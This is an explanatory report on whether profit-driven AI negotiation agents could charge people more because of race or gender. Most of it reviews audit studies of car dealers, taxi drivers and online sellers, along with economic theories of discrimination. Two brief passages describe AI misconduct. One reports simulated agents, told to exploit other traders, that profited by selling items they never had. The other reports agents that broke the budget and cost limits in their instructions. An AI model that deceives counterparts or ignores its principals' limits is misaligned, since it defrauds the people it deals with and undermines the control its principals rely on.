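# Will AI agents that bargain for profit discriminate by race and gender?

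## What are negotiation agents, and when is a bargained price discriminatory?

A negotiation agent is an AI system that exchanges offers with another party and can close a deal on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. The other party, called its counterpart, may be a person or another agent. Most negotiation agents now run on a large language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, so they can haggle by chat or text message much as a salesperson would.

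When a price is not fixed, a seller can charge two customers different amounts for the same thing, and the customers seldom find out. In the early 1990s, researchers sent trained testers to car dealers in Chicago, and the dealers quoted higher prices to Black and female testers than to white men who bargained in the same way. Companies and consumers now use software to bargain for them, often instructing it to get the best price.

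### How an agent bargains

A negotiation agent works from written instructions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, used a typical set when they had language models buy and sell cars, electronics and property with each other. Both the buyer's and the seller's instructions include the retail price and the product's features. The seller's also include the wholesale cost, and the buyer's include a budget. Each side also gets a goal (the most profit for the seller, the biggest discount for the buyer), a limit it must not cross, and rules of conduct, such as not revealing the budget.

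The buyer opens with a first offer. The seller's model reads its instructions and the conversation so far, then writes a reply, usually with a price in it. The buyer's model then accepts, walks away or continues negotiating. Zhu and colleagues stopped any negotiation that reached 30 rounds and counted it as a failure. The limits in the instructions are only text, and some agents broke them, buyers by spending more than their budget and sellers by selling below cost.

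Commercial systems can split a turn into smaller steps. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that staff at the Chinese technology company Alibaba built for people selling second-hand goods on Xianyu, one of China's largest online flea markets. One component works out what price the buyer has proposed, calculating it if the buyer writes something like "how about a 20% discount". A planner then chooses whether to name a price, counter, hold at the seller's bottom price, answer a question or close. The system also picks a persuasive tactic at random, such as stressing quality, adding free shipping or warning that the item may soon be gone. If the move needs a price, the system picks that at random too, between a lower and an upper bound. Finally, the language model writes the message.

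No step in that sequence involves finding out who the buyer is. But the planner's input is the whole chat, including anything the buyer reveals. One of the persuasive manners also includes "identity recognition" as a way to resonate with the buyer. Kong and colleagues do not explain the phrase, and it may only mean finding common ground.

### Where firms use them

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that around a fifth of them had signed standard terms that often nobody had negotiated, because hiring enough human buyers to negotiate them would have cost more than it saved. Walmart gave the job to a chatbot from the company Pactum. In the pilot, the chatbot closed deals with 64% of the suppliers, in 11 days on average, and saved Walmart 1.5%. By late 2022 it was closing deals with 68% and saving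 3%, according to *Chatbot Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Firms give such systems different amounts of freedom. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms without human approval for low-margin goods that it buys often, while at the shipping company Maersk a human expert still approves the final agreement.

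Shoppers are more likely to encounter Nibble, a bot that online shops place on their product pages. RetailWire's *Do Online Shoppers Want To Haggle?* (2023) describes a "Negotiate Price" button that opens a chat, where the shopper can get a discount or free shipping, for example by agreeing to buy within a certain time. The retailer Industry West sets what the bot may agree to and offers it on roughly 70% to 80% of its products, according to Digital Commerce 360. The fashion retailer ASOS has also used it. Fortune (2024) reported that Nibble appeals to shops partly because they can avoid a blanket discount.

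Car dealers have begun using negotiation agents too. In 2026 a customer of BMW Toronto exchanged texts with "Quinn" about selling his 2021 BMW X3 back to the dealership, not knowing that Quinn was a chatbot. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) gives the offer as 27,162.79 Canadian dollars, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. He asked for 28,000, and according to The Autopian the bot answered that this "sounds reasonable". The dealership valued the car at closer to 20,000. It said the chatbot had mistaken the loan balance for the price the dealer should pay, and withdrew the offer, but honoured it after a broadcaster called. Only humans now make its buyback offers. The error favoured the customer, but the chatbot had based its offer on a fact about him that had no bearing on the car's value.

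### One haggle in numbers

Suppose a car costs a dealer $20,000, and each of two buyers would pay at most $22,500. That maximum is the buyer's reservation price. The dealer's reservation price is the least it would accept, which we assume for simplicity equals its cost. Any price between $20,000 and $22,500 leaves both sides better off than no sale. The $2,500 difference between the reservation prices is the surplus, and bargaining determines how the buyer and dealer split it. The dealer's share is the markup, which is the price minus the cost, stated in dollars or as a percentage of the cost.

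The two buyers say the same things. Buyer A pays $20,600 and buyer B pays $21,700.

| | Buyer A | Buyer B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,600 | $21,700 |
| Dealer's markup | $600 (3%) | $1,700 (8.5%) |
| Surplus the buyer keeps | $1,900 | $800 |
| Dealer's share of the surplus | 24% | 68% |

The $1,100 difference is only about 5% of the car's price, but the dealer's markup on B is nearly three times its markup on A.

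B still buys a car for $800 less than the most B would have paid, and has no obvious reason to feel cheated. An experiment with real goods suggests that people easily miss this kind of loss. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let the company's Claude models trade their belongings for them, with no human involvement once trading began. Some versions of the market randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. People with the weaker model got worse prices, yet the average fairness ratings of the deals were nearly identical, at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides. The participants were colleagues trading cheap items, so car buyers might be more alert, but they would still need to know what someone else had paid.

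The $1,100 doesn't prove anything about the dealer either. The Xianyu agent draws its counteroffers at random, so two identical buyers could get different prices from it by luck. From here on, "price gap" means the average difference in price between two groups whose members negotiate identically. Finding one requires enough pairs like A and B for the luck to average out.

### Why two buyers pay different prices

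Some prices differ only because the seller bargains with each buyer separately. A shop that uses Nibble expects to sell the same mattress at several prices. Shoppers may dislike that, but no group is disadvantaged if the high and low prices are spread evenly across groups.

Other prices differ because people bargain differently or from different positions. The textbook example is patience, whose effect is easy to calculate in a game that *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) took from earlier experiments. Two players have up to three rounds to divide 100 points, and both get nothing if they never agree. The first player proposes in rounds one and three, and the second in round two. Each round of delay reduces the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second's by 60%. If both care only about their own payoff, the outcome can be worked out backwards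 from round three. In that round the first player could demand all 100 points, which would be worth 36 by then (100 × 0.6 × 0.6). To prevent that, the second player would have to offer 60 points in round two, also worth 36, and would keep 40, worth 16. So the first player needs to offer only 16 points in round one. If the second player lost just 40% per round, the first would have to offer 24. Real players depart from these predictions, partly because they care about fairness. Still, a buyer whose old car has just broken down is in a weaker position than one who can wait.

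An agent's bargaining style also affects the outcome. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from 253 competitors. Agents with warm instructions reached agreement more often but took less of the value when they did, while dominant agents took more. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyer agents with large budgets won smaller discounts on the same products, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. The budget, in effect a reservation price, seems to have influenced how they bargained.

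That leaves prices that differ because of who the buyer is. Fu and colleagues found a mild example unrelated to race or gender. People playing the same game for the same points offered more to a human counterpart than to an AI one. In a more serious example, the Chicago testers were quoted different prices depending on their race and gender. They all followed the same bargaining script, so differences in manner could not explain the quotes.

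In practice the last two explanations overlap. If a dealer takes $400 off for any buyer who mentions a rival's quote, and 60% of men and 40% of women mention one, women pay $80 more on average. A man and a woman who say the same thing still pay the same price, so the price gap as defined above is zero. The definition misses a real disadvantage, which needs a different name, but it is worth keeping because it isolates what the seller does in response to identity.

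In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a dealer opens $500 higher with women. Disparate impact means that a rule affects a protected group worse than others, without justification, even though the rule does not mention the group. The $400 rule might qualify as disparate impact, depending on whether the dealer could justify it.

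Two more terms describe how a buyer's identity can affect the price. A cue is anything that signals group membership. A dealer in a showroom sees the buyer's face and hears their voice, while an agent in a text chat may have only a name, a dialect, an address or something the buyer mentions. A proxy is a feature other than race or gender that correlates with one of them and can stand in for it. The same fact can be both. An address is a cue when it suggests the buyer's race, and it becomes a proxy once the seller's prices depend on it. Proxies blur the legal distinction because a rule about addresses can track race closely without mentioning it.

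### What "profit-seeking" can mean

The simplest way to make an agent seek profit is to tell it to. Zhu and colleagues did so with their sellers, and Kong and colleagues give the goal as selling "at the highest possible price". Such an instruction may have less effect than expected. Some participants in Project Deal asked for aggressive bargaining, but after Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices, the request had no statistically significant effect on sale prices. A stronger instruction can have a larger effect. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market of 100 agents and told 20 of them to exploit the other traders. Those agents' average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly because they sold items they never had.

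A developer can also train an agent for profit. In reinforcement learning, the model goes through many negotiations, each outcome gets a score, and training makes the conduct that led to high scores more likely. If the score is the price, the model gradually adopts whatever conduct raised the price, and no one has to specify that conduct. Revilla and Saenz mention that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with a given supplier, though they do not say how it learned.

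A firm can also try several agents and keep the one that earns most. In Project Deal, the stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, and the weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across items that sold more than once, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller, in a market where the median price was $12. A firm that saw those results would easily choose the stronger model. But the choice can depend on whether the firm measures profit per sale or total profit. Among the older models that Zhu and colleagues compared, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit rate per sale but closed few deals, while GPT-4.1 earned the most overall, about 13 times as much as the weakest seller. The firm can't tell from either measure which customers the profit came from.

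An agent can be profit-seeking in all of these ways at once. A developer may train it on prices, and a firm may then choose it for its earnings and instruct it to maximise profit. If two buyers say the same things and are willing to pay the same amount, would such an agent charge more to the one who is Black or a woman?

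## What did studies of human sellers find?

The best evidence that sellers treat identical bargainers differently still comes from studies of Chicago car dealers. The legal scholar Ian Ayres published a pilot study in 1991. According to his later summary (Ayres 1995), dealers asked white women for markups 40% higher than white men's, Black men for more than twice the white men's markup, and Black women for more than three times. A larger study later confirmed the gaps, but in that one Black men, not Black women, got the worst quotes.

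### The Chicago tests

*Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (Ayres and Siegelman, 1995) reports a paired audit, a test in which two matched people who differ only in the trait being studied meet the same seller. In each of 153 pairs of visits, a white man and a tester who was Black, a woman or both bargained for the same model at the same Chicago-area dealership, usually within a few days of each other. The 38 testers asked about nine models, from compacts to standard-size cars, both American and imported. The researchers randomly chose the dealerships, the testers sent to each one and which tester in a pair went first.

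All the testers were between 28 and 32, had three or four years of education after high school and, in the researchers' judgment, had average looks. They wore similar sportswear and arrived in similar rented cars. If a salesperson asked, they gave matching answers about their job (systems analyst at a large bank, for example) and said they lived in a prosperous neighbourhood. Each tester spent two days memorising the script and practising mock negotiations. None knew that the study was about discrimination or that a second tester would visit the same dealer, so they had no reason to produce the result the researchers might have expected.

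The testers followed a script that left them little to decide. Each tester picked out a car, mentioned already having financing, and waited up to five minutes for an offer before asking for one. After the first offer, the tester waited another five minutes, then countered with the researchers' estimate of the dealer's cost, based on published price guides. If the salesperson lowered the price, the tester continued in one of two ways, depending on the dealership.

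Suppose the car cost the dealer $10,000 and has a sticker price of $12,500. The tester bids $10,000 and the salesperson comes down to $11,400. At some dealerships the testers split the difference, so the next bid would be halfway between the two, at $10,700. At the others they ignored how far the salesperson had moved and raised their bid by a fixed 20% of the distance that remained to the sticker price:

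next bid = last bid + 0.2 × (sticker price − last bid)

In the example, this gives $10,500, then $10,900, then $11,220, with each concession smaller than the one before. A visit ended when the salesperson tried to accept a bid or refused to go on. No tester bought a car, and those whose bid was accepted said they needed to think about it and left.

Ayres and Siegelman then calculated how much profit the dealer would have made at its first offer and at its last.

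| Testers | Visits | Profit at first offer | Profit at final offer | Final gap to white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men (18) | 153 | $1,019 | $564 | |
| White women (7) | 53 | $1,127 | $657 | $92 |
| Black women (8) | 60 | $1,337 | $975 | $411 |
| Black men (5) | 40 | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,101 |

Dealers' final offers would have earned them nearly three times as much from a Black man as from a white man. The markup was 14.6% of the car's cost for Black men and 5.2% for white men, roughly the gap between buyers A and B in the earlier example. For Black women, the paper's table of averages misprints the final gap as $246. The correct figure is $411, which is both the difference between the two means and the result of a regression later in the paper.

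Black male testers got the worst first offers and also gained the least by haggling. White men bargained away 45% of the profit in the dealer's first offer, compared with 15% for Black men, but these differences in concessions were not statistically significant.

Raw averages could mislead if Black men had happened to visit more expensive dealerships. Random assignment makes that unlikely, and comparing the two visits within each pair corrects for it directly. Ayres and Siegelman treated the profit on each visit as the sum of an effect of the tester's group, an effect common to both visits in the pair (such as the dealership's usual prices) and chance. Subtracting one visit's profit from the other's cancels the common effect. By this method, dealers' final offers were $1,061 higher for Black men than for their white partners, and $405 higher for Black women. The estimate for white women,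 $129, was not statistically significant.

The whole gap for Black men was present in the first offer, before the tester had named any price. The gap for Black women grew from $281 to $405 during the bargaining. In 43.5% of the pairs, the white man was offered a lower price at the start than his partner was offered after a full negotiation.

### How far to trust the result

Researchers can't assign race at random, so the comparison depends on the testers having behaved alike. The best reason to think they did is that the gap appeared in first offers, when testers had done little except choose a car and wait. Ayres and Siegelman also looked for individual testers who got consistently better or worse quotes than the rest of their group, and found little sign of any. That check would miss a mannerism shared by all the Black men, of whom there were only five, but a mannerism seems unlikely to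 have added $1,061 to an opening quote.

The order of the visits could also have affected the quotes. Dealers quoted the first tester in a pair about $200 more than the second, a surprisingly large difference, though not statistically significant. The order was random, so it shouldn't have favoured either group.

The way visits ended probably made the gap look smaller than it was. Dealers tried to accept a bid in 25.6% of the white men's visits and 14.9% of the others. A dealer who accepts a bid might have gone lower, so the final figures understate how well some white men could have done. But the script may have exaggerated the final gap. Castillo, Petrie and colleagues (2013) point out in *Gender differences in bargaining outcomes* that when buyers respond to the seller's price, the final price can partly reflect the first one. For example, a buyer who splits the difference bids more to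 a dealer who asks for more. Some of the gap in final offers may come from the gap in first offers, so the two should not be counted as separate findings.

A more serious limitation is that ordinary customers don't all follow the same script. Opening at the dealer's cost shows that a buyer has done some research, which many buyers haven't. Ayres and Siegelman warn that if Black and white customers usually bargain differently, the difference in real sales could be larger or smaller than in their tests. They suspected that the dealers were acting less on dislike than on guesses about what each customer would pay, but did not think their data strongly supported any single explanation.

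### Do buyers end up paying the difference?

The test visits produced quotes, but a real customer can reject a quote and go elsewhere. In *Dealer Price Discrimination in New Car Purchases*, Goldberg (1996) instead studied what people had paid, using purchases reported in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. She found no difference by race or gender in the average or median markup. The car model, the local market and the kind of purchase, such as a trade-in or a first-time purchase, helped explain the discounts.

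Lecture notes from NYU Stern reproduce her estimates from 1,279 purchases. Minority buyers got about $275 less off the price than comparable white buyers, and women about $130 less than men, but chance could easily account for both differences. The sample was small for this purpose, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about $790 less off for minority buyers to about $240 more. That range rules out an average difference as large as the $1,061 that Black men faced in Chicago, but not one of $405.

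Goldberg did find that minority buyers' prices varied more. At the low end of the discount range, minority men got $784 less off than white men (the regression has a separate term for minority women). They got $453 more off at the high end, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Goldberg uses this spread to reconcile her results with the Chicago tests. The NYU Stern notes explain that reservation prices may vary more among Black buyers than among white buyers, even if the averages are similar. A dealer could then open high with every Black customer to find the few who will pay a high price, and come down for those who resist. Opening quotes would differ by race even though average prices paid would be the same. The lecturer who wrote the notes also guesses that groups have different bargaining habits and that a single script suits some of them better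 than others. He thinks readers should worry that the Chicago gap was so similar at the first and final offers, presumably because real bargaining ought to have changed it.

Even if Goldberg is right, the practice harms Black customers. Those who accept a high opening price pay hundreds of dollars extra because of the dealer's guess about their group, and those who reject it have to bargain harder than white customers to reach the same price.

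A much larger set of sales suggests that there was an average difference after all. In *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination*, Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso (2001) studied records of 671,468 new-car purchases at 3,562 US dealerships from January 1999 to February 2000. The records did not state the buyer's race, so the researchers inferred it from surnames, for Hispanic and Asian buyers, and from the make-up of the buyer's census block group, an area of about 1,100 people. Black buyers paid 2.0% more than white buyers for the same car, or $460, and Hispanic buyers paid 2.3% more, or $530. The average markup over the dealer's invoice price was only $1,700, so the markup on these buyers was almost 30% higher.

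Women paid 0.2% more than men across the whole sample. That figure is probably too low, because husbands may have bargained for some of the cars registered in their wives' names. For small cars, which women are more likely to buy alone, the difference was 0.43%, or about $98.

Prices in the larger data set also varied more among Black buyers than among white buyers, as Goldberg had found. Black buyers paid 0.7% more than white buyers at the tenth percentile of prices, where buyers did well, and 2.5% more at the ninetieth. The gap at the tenth percentile conflicts with Goldberg's explanation, which requires Black buyers who resist to do as well as anyone else.

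These customers did not all bargain in the same way, so the differences are not price gaps as defined earlier. Some of the premium may come from what buyers knew or how they negotiated. When Scott Morton and colleagues adjusted for the income, education, wealth and occupations of each buyer's neighbourhood, the premium fell to 1.5% for Black buyers and 1.1% for Hispanic buyers. They then separated customers who traded in a car from those who didn't, reasoning that someone who already has a car can drive from dealer to dealer. Black buyers without a trade-in paid 1.9% more than white buyers, while those with one paid 0.8% more. Hispanic buyers with a trade-in paid 0.6% more. The researchers conclude that differences in income, education and how easily buyers could shop around account for about 65% of the premium, and that dealers were probably not responding to race as such.

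The problem with that conclusion is that a salesperson can't see a customer's education or how many other dealers she can visit. If he uses her race to guess at these things, a regression that controls for them will attribute the effect to education and searching instead of race. Scott Morton and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote. They also accept that they could never establish disparate treatment from their data without seeing the dealers' offers.

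*Pervasive Prejudice?* (Ayres, 2001) reports a smaller study of completed sales at a single dealer, in which Black buyers paid $400 to $500 more. So Black buyers seem to have paid more on average, but the difference was less than half of what Black men faced in the Chicago tests.

Group averages also hide a lot of variation between individuals. Sagl used data on pickup trucks that identify the buyers to estimate that tailoring prices to each consumer would raise profits by around 19% compared with one uniform price, while basing prices only on coarse demographics would lower profits by 0.3%.

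### When the seller sees less, or the buyer knows more

Some buyers in Scott Morton and colleagues' data had used Autobytel.com, a website where shoppers could look up a car's invoice price and request a quote. The site passed the shopper's name, address and contact details to a dealer, and a salesperson replied with a price by email or telephone. Users paid about 1.2% less than other buyers. Black users saved an additional 1.2%, which offset most of the 1.5% premium that remained after the neighbourhood adjustments. The premium for Hispanic users disappeared. Women's extra saving over men was much smaller, at about $25.

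People who shopped for cars online in 1999 may have been unusually determined to get a good price. Only 3.1% of the buyers in the sample had used Autobytel, and the figure was 1% in neighbourhoods that were more than three-quarters Black and Hispanic. To correct for this, the researchers used facts that should affect whether someone uses the site but not what they pay, such as how many people in their city had internet access at work. After the correction, there was still an extra saving for Hispanic buyers, of 2.9%. For Black buyers the corrected saving was 33%, which the researchers call unreasonably large. The sample had only 98 users from heavily Black neighbourhoods. The result for Black buyers therefore rests on the simpler comparison without this correction, which could partly reflect who chose to use the site.

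It is also hard to say which feature of the site helped. Its users knew the invoice price, and the salesperson couldn't see their clothes, body language or car. Autobytel also encouraged dealers to quote a firm price and to pay internet sales staff per car sold rather than by the profit on each, though many dealers ignored the advice. In a survey of dealerships, 42% said their first internet price left no room for negotiation.

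The dealers could still guess a buyer's race from the name and address. Scott Morton and colleagues see this as further evidence that dealers weren't setting prices by race, though they admit that Autobytel's dealers may have been less inclined to discriminate than other dealers. A negotiation agent in a text chat is in much the same position, but a developer who rewards it for the profit on each sale gives it the incentive that Autobytel wanted its dealers to remove.

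The effect of the buyer's knowledge is easier to study separately. Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2017), in *Repairing the Damage*, had callers ask car repair shops for quotes. Some callers seemed to know the market price, some cited a wrong one and others seemed to have no idea. The shops quoted women higher prices than men when the callers seemed uninformed, but the difference disappeared when callers mentioned a price for the repair. An explicit figure like this, given to a negotiator or a model, is called a numeric reference.

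The shops quoted more to callers who cited a higher price, so a caller who overestimated the cost of the repair was likely to pay more. Busse and colleagues also found that shops were more likely to reduce the price when a woman asked than when a man did. Women who ask may therefore recover part of the extra amount they were first quoted, although a caller who knows nothing about repair prices may not realise that a reduction is possible.

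The Chicago tests suggest that citing an accurate figure doesn't always shrink the gap. Every tester named the dealer's approximate cost, and the gap for Black men was the same size afterwards. Timing may explain the difference, since the repair shops heard the figure before they quoted a price and the car dealers heard it after. Alternatively, knowledge may matter more for gaps by gender than for gaps by race. Busse and colleagues tested only for gaps by gender, and in Chicago the gap for white women was too small to measure reliably.

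### When buyers see only a hand

Two experiments with online sales showed buyers almost nothing about the seller except skin colour. In both, the Black person was the seller, so any discrimination would have come from the buyers.

Doleac and Stein (2010), in *The Visible Hand*, placed 1,200 classified advertisements for new iPods on local websites across the United States. Each advertisement had a photograph of the iPod in a man's hand, which was Black, white, or white with a wrist tattoo. The asking price was $90, $110 or $130, and the researchers answered every interested buyer with the same scripted emails. Black sellers got 13% fewer genuine responses than white sellers and 18% fewer offers. The average offer they received was $5.72 (11%) lower. The tattooed sellers did about as badly, with offers 10% lower.

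Most of that 11% difference arose because Black sellers' advertisements were more likely to get no offers, and Doleac and Stein counted each advertisement without an offer as an offer of zero. Among advertisements that got at least one, the average offer was $85.76 for white sellers and $83.78 for Black sellers, a difference of about 2%. Someone who compared only these offers would have concluded that race hardly mattered. Similarly, if a negotiation agent gives up sooner on some customers, a comparison of its completed deals won't show the deals those customers missed.

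Buyers also gave a name in fewer of their emailed responses to Black sellers (30%) than to white sellers (39%). Doleac and Stein interpret this as a sign of lower trust. Buyers expected to meet the seller in person and hand over cash, so some may have worried about theft or fraud.

The difference was larger on eBay, even though buyers there had much less to worry about, because they never met the seller and eBay insured the purchase. Ayres, Banaji and Jolls (2015), in *Race effects on eBay*, auctioned baseball cards photographed in either a dark-skinned or a light-skinned hand. The cards in dark-skinned hands sold for about 20% less, which was only 90 cents each because the cards were cheap. However, according to Pacific Standard's *The Effects of Race on eBay Auction Pricing*, there were 394 auctions, and the cards in Black hands were on average more valuable.

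An auction involves no script or haggling, and the bidders knew almost nothing about the seller, but one visible cue to the seller's race was enough to lower the price. An AI agent selling for a Black owner could also get lower bids if its listing reveals the owner's race, even if the agent itself behaves fairly.

Face-to-face trading in the same goods has produced similar results. The economist John List ran an audit at a baseball card show in which Black and white participants negotiated with card dealers. According to Doleac and Stein, the disadvantage in average offers ranged from 3% to 30%. List's participants were ordinary visitors to the show, so they differed in more than race, and the comparison is less controlled than one between photographs of hands.

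### A market where men pay more

Sellers do not always charge women more than men. Castillo and colleagues studied taxis in Lima, Peru, where cabs have no meters and passengers agree on a fare through the window before they get in. The researchers trained six men and six women to bargain for fares on 30 busy routes on weekday mornings. They matched the men and women in pairs by age, height and appearance, and dressed everyone in dark trousers and a plain dark shirt. The passengers carried hidden recorders so the researchers could check that they followed the script.

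A passenger asked what the trip would cost and then answered every price with the same offer, between 3 and 6 soles depending on the route, until the driver agreed or drove away. If the driver agreed, the passenger took the ride and paid for it. Only the driver could change the price, so the outcome showed how low the driver was willing to go. In Chicago, the outcome could also depend on how the buyer responded to a high opening price.

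The passengers completed 1,090 negotiations, all with male drivers. The drivers' first prices averaged 6.8 soles, and 62.5% of the negotiations ended without a deal. Drivers quoted men higher first prices than women, held out for higher final prices from men and refused men more often.

There are two obvious explanations. The drivers may have thought men would pay more. That would be statistical discrimination, which means using group membership to guess something unobserved. Or they may have preferred female passengers, or disliked being pressed by another man. That would be taste-based discrimination, which means treating a group worse out of dislike, even when this lowers the seller's own profit.

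Castillo and colleagues tested whether drivers charged men more because they expected men to pay more or because they simply preferred women. In about 70% of the negotiations, a second taxi had stopped behind the first to wait for the talks to fail. In a new experiment, passengers asked the first driver for a price, visibly turned it down and walked over to the second taxi. Rejecting the first fare showed that they wouldn't pay whatever a driver asked. The price gap should then shrink if it came from drivers' expectations, but not if it came from a preference for women.

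Drivers of the first taxi again quoted men higher prices. At the second taxi, men and women got the same opening prices, final prices and rate of refusals. Women did no better at the second taxi than at the first, so the gap closed entirely because drivers treated men better. The remaining alternative explanation was that only the drivers of first taxis disliked male passengers. To test it, the researchers worked out how the gap should respond to market conditions under each theory. Only statistical discrimination fitted what the drivers did.

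The experiment shows that a gap can run in either direction, and that one credible sign that a buyer is willing to walk away can remove it. Castillo and colleagues mention a similar result from a study by Gneezy and others, in which disabled drivers stopped getting worse treatment once they said they would look for other options. The taxi experiment involved 12 passengers in one city, in a market with so many taxis that drivers spent about half their time looking for customers. It doesn't show that women generally have an advantage in bargaining, or that the Chicago dealers had the same motive.

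## Why would a seller who wants only profit charge one group more?

A seller who cares only about profit will charge a group more whenever a high price earns more from that group than a low one. This can happen even if the group is poorer and would pay less on average, as long as enough of its members would accept a very high price. Dislike or a false stereotype can lead to the same quotes, but both cost the seller money, whereas correctly guessing what customers will pay increases profit.

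### Dislike, inference and false beliefs

The economist Gary Becker set out the theory of taste-based discrimination in 1957. In his model of hiring, a prejudiced employer acts as if a Black worker's wage were higher than it is, by a fraction d that measures the strength of the prejudice. Suppose Black workers earn $20 an hour and equally productive white workers earn $22. An employer with a d of 0.05 acts as if the Black worker's wage were $21, and still hires the Black worker. An employer with a d of 0.2 acts as if it were $24, and so hires a white worker and spends $2 an hour more than necessary. According to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination*, his central observation was that discrimination is costly for the discriminator as well as the victim.

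A prejudiced car dealer would want a higher markup from Black customers as compensation for dealing with them. The prejudice could be the owner's, the salesperson's or that of other customers the dealer is afraid of losing. If prejudice causes the price gap, the gap should depend on who owns the dealership, who is selling or who else shops there.

Statistical discrimination, or guessing about a customer from the customer's group, requires no prejudice. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, distinguish two classic versions, both about hiring. Edmund Phelps (1972) assumed that the groups already differ on average and that employers know it. Kenneth Arrow (1973) showed that employers' expectations can create the difference. Something similar could happen in car sales. If every dealer quotes women high prices, women gain little from visiting a second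 dealer, so they shop around less, and dealers are then right to expect this. In either version, the price gap should shrink when the seller learns more about the individual, as it did in Lima once a passenger had turned down a fare.

Both versions assume that the seller's beliefs are correct. Bohren and colleagues use the term "inaccurate statistical discrimination" for cases where those beliefs are wrong, because of a stereotype or a lack of information. False beliefs can last a long time if nothing corrects them. For example, a dealer who never quotes a group a low price won't find out how many of its members would have accepted one.

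### How the poorer group can get the higher quote

Sellers can quote poorer customers higher prices than richer ones, even though poorer customers can afford less and have more reason to spend time looking for a bargain. Ayres and Siegelman give two reasons. First, a reservation price is the most a customer would pay at this particular dealership. Someone who thinks the sticker price is fixed, or has no car to drive to the next dealer, may accept a quote that a richer and better-informed customer would refuse. Second, a group's average reservation price isn't what matters most to the seller.

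Suppose a dealer makes each customer one take-it-or-leave-it quote. All amounts are dollars above the dealer's cost. In group A, 90% of customers would pay up to $500 and 10% would pay up to $2,000. In group B, 72% would pay up to $100 and 28% would pay up to $2,000. On average, customers in group A would pay up to $650 and customers in group B slightly less, $632.

At a quote of $500, everyone in A buys, but the only B customers who buy are the 28% who would pay $2,000, for an average of $140 per B customer. At $2,000, 10% of A and the same 28% of B buy. The table shows the average profit per customer, including those who leave without buying.

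| Quote | Group A | Group B | All customers, if A is 80% | All customers, if A is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to everyone | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $500 to everyone | $500 | $140 | $428 | $320 |
| $2,000 to everyone | $200 | $560 | $272 | $380 |
| $500 to A, $2,000 to B | $500 | $560 | $512 | $530 |

The dealer makes the most profit by quoting $500 to group A and $2,000 to group B. Two customers who would each pay $2,000 and behave identically get quotes $1,500 apart because of their group.

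When A makes up 80% of customers, a dealer who must quote everyone the same price chooses $500. Setting a separate price for each group raises profit from $428 to $512 per customer, and all of the extra $84 comes from B. The 28% of B who buy each pay $1,500 more. A still pays $500, and the rest of B wouldn't have bought at $500 either.

When the groups are the same size, the best single price is $2,000. Pricing by group then lowers A's quote to $500 and leaves B's unchanged. So a rule against group pricing would protect B in the first case, but here it would only make the car more expensive for A. The rule protects B only when A makes up more than about 58% of customers, because enough of them would then refuse a high single price.

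Real dealers can lower a quote that a customer rejects, so a high opening price is less risky for them. Haggling also makes the theories harder to test, because, as Ayres and Siegelman warn, the effects of both prejudice and guesswork become much harder to predict once buyer and seller trade offers.

With the same numbers, dealers with different motives can quote the same price, so one motive is easily mistaken for another. Suppose three dealers all quote $2,000 to Black customers. The first dealer's Black customers do resemble group B. The other two dealers' Black customers resemble group A, so quoting $500 would earn more. The second dealer dislikes them enough that each sale feels like a loss of $400. A $500 sale is therefore worth only $100 to him. At $2,000, only one customer in ten buys, but each sale is worth $1,600 to him, an average of $160 per customer, so he prefers the higher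 quote. The third dealer doesn't dislike Black customers but wrongly believes that his resemble group B.

| Reason for the $2,000 quote | Profit per customer | Profit at $500 | Quote after seeing the true figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inference | $560 | $140 | $2,000 |
| Dislike | $200 | $500 | $2,000 |
| False belief | $200 | $500 | $500 |

A researcher who saw only quotes and profits could not tell the dealer with the false belief from the one who dislikes the customers. Anyone who assumed that dealers' beliefs about their customers are accurate would conclude that both dealers were prejudiced. Bohren and colleagues reviewed papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018, and found that fewer than 7% allowed for false beliefs in their analysis.

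Bohren and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a hiring experiment. Some participants answered a set of questions, and others, acting as employers, saw 20 profiles of these workers and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. The profiles gave details such as nationality, gender and age but no test results. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. When asked what they expected, employers wrongly thought Americans had done much worse. The usual reasoning would have missed this mistake and concluded that employers disliked Americans. After seeing each group's true average, employers adjusted their offers in the right direction.

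### What the Chicago dealers' behaviour suggests

Ayres and Siegelman looked for the dealers' motives in the notes their testers made after each visit. If owners charged Black customers more out of dislike, Black testers should have done better at Black-owned dealerships. They didn't, but the researchers could identify only nine such dealerships and could not rule out a difference of about $800 in either direction. They also note that salespeople who were not white men handled 23% of the visits. It is plausible, though untested, that an owner who works with such employees every day would not need an extra $500 to put up with a similar customer for an hour.

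The salesperson's race and gender made no measurable difference either. In Ayres's pilot study, Black and female testers got their best deals from white men. Salespeople in the larger study also spent more time with testers who were not white men, an average of 40.8 minutes against 36.2 for white men. Someone who disliked these customers would presumably want them gone sooner, though Ayres and Siegelman admit that a hostile salesperson might enjoy wasting a customer's time. Testers reported openly racist or sexist remarks in about 4% of visits, so there was certainly some dislike.

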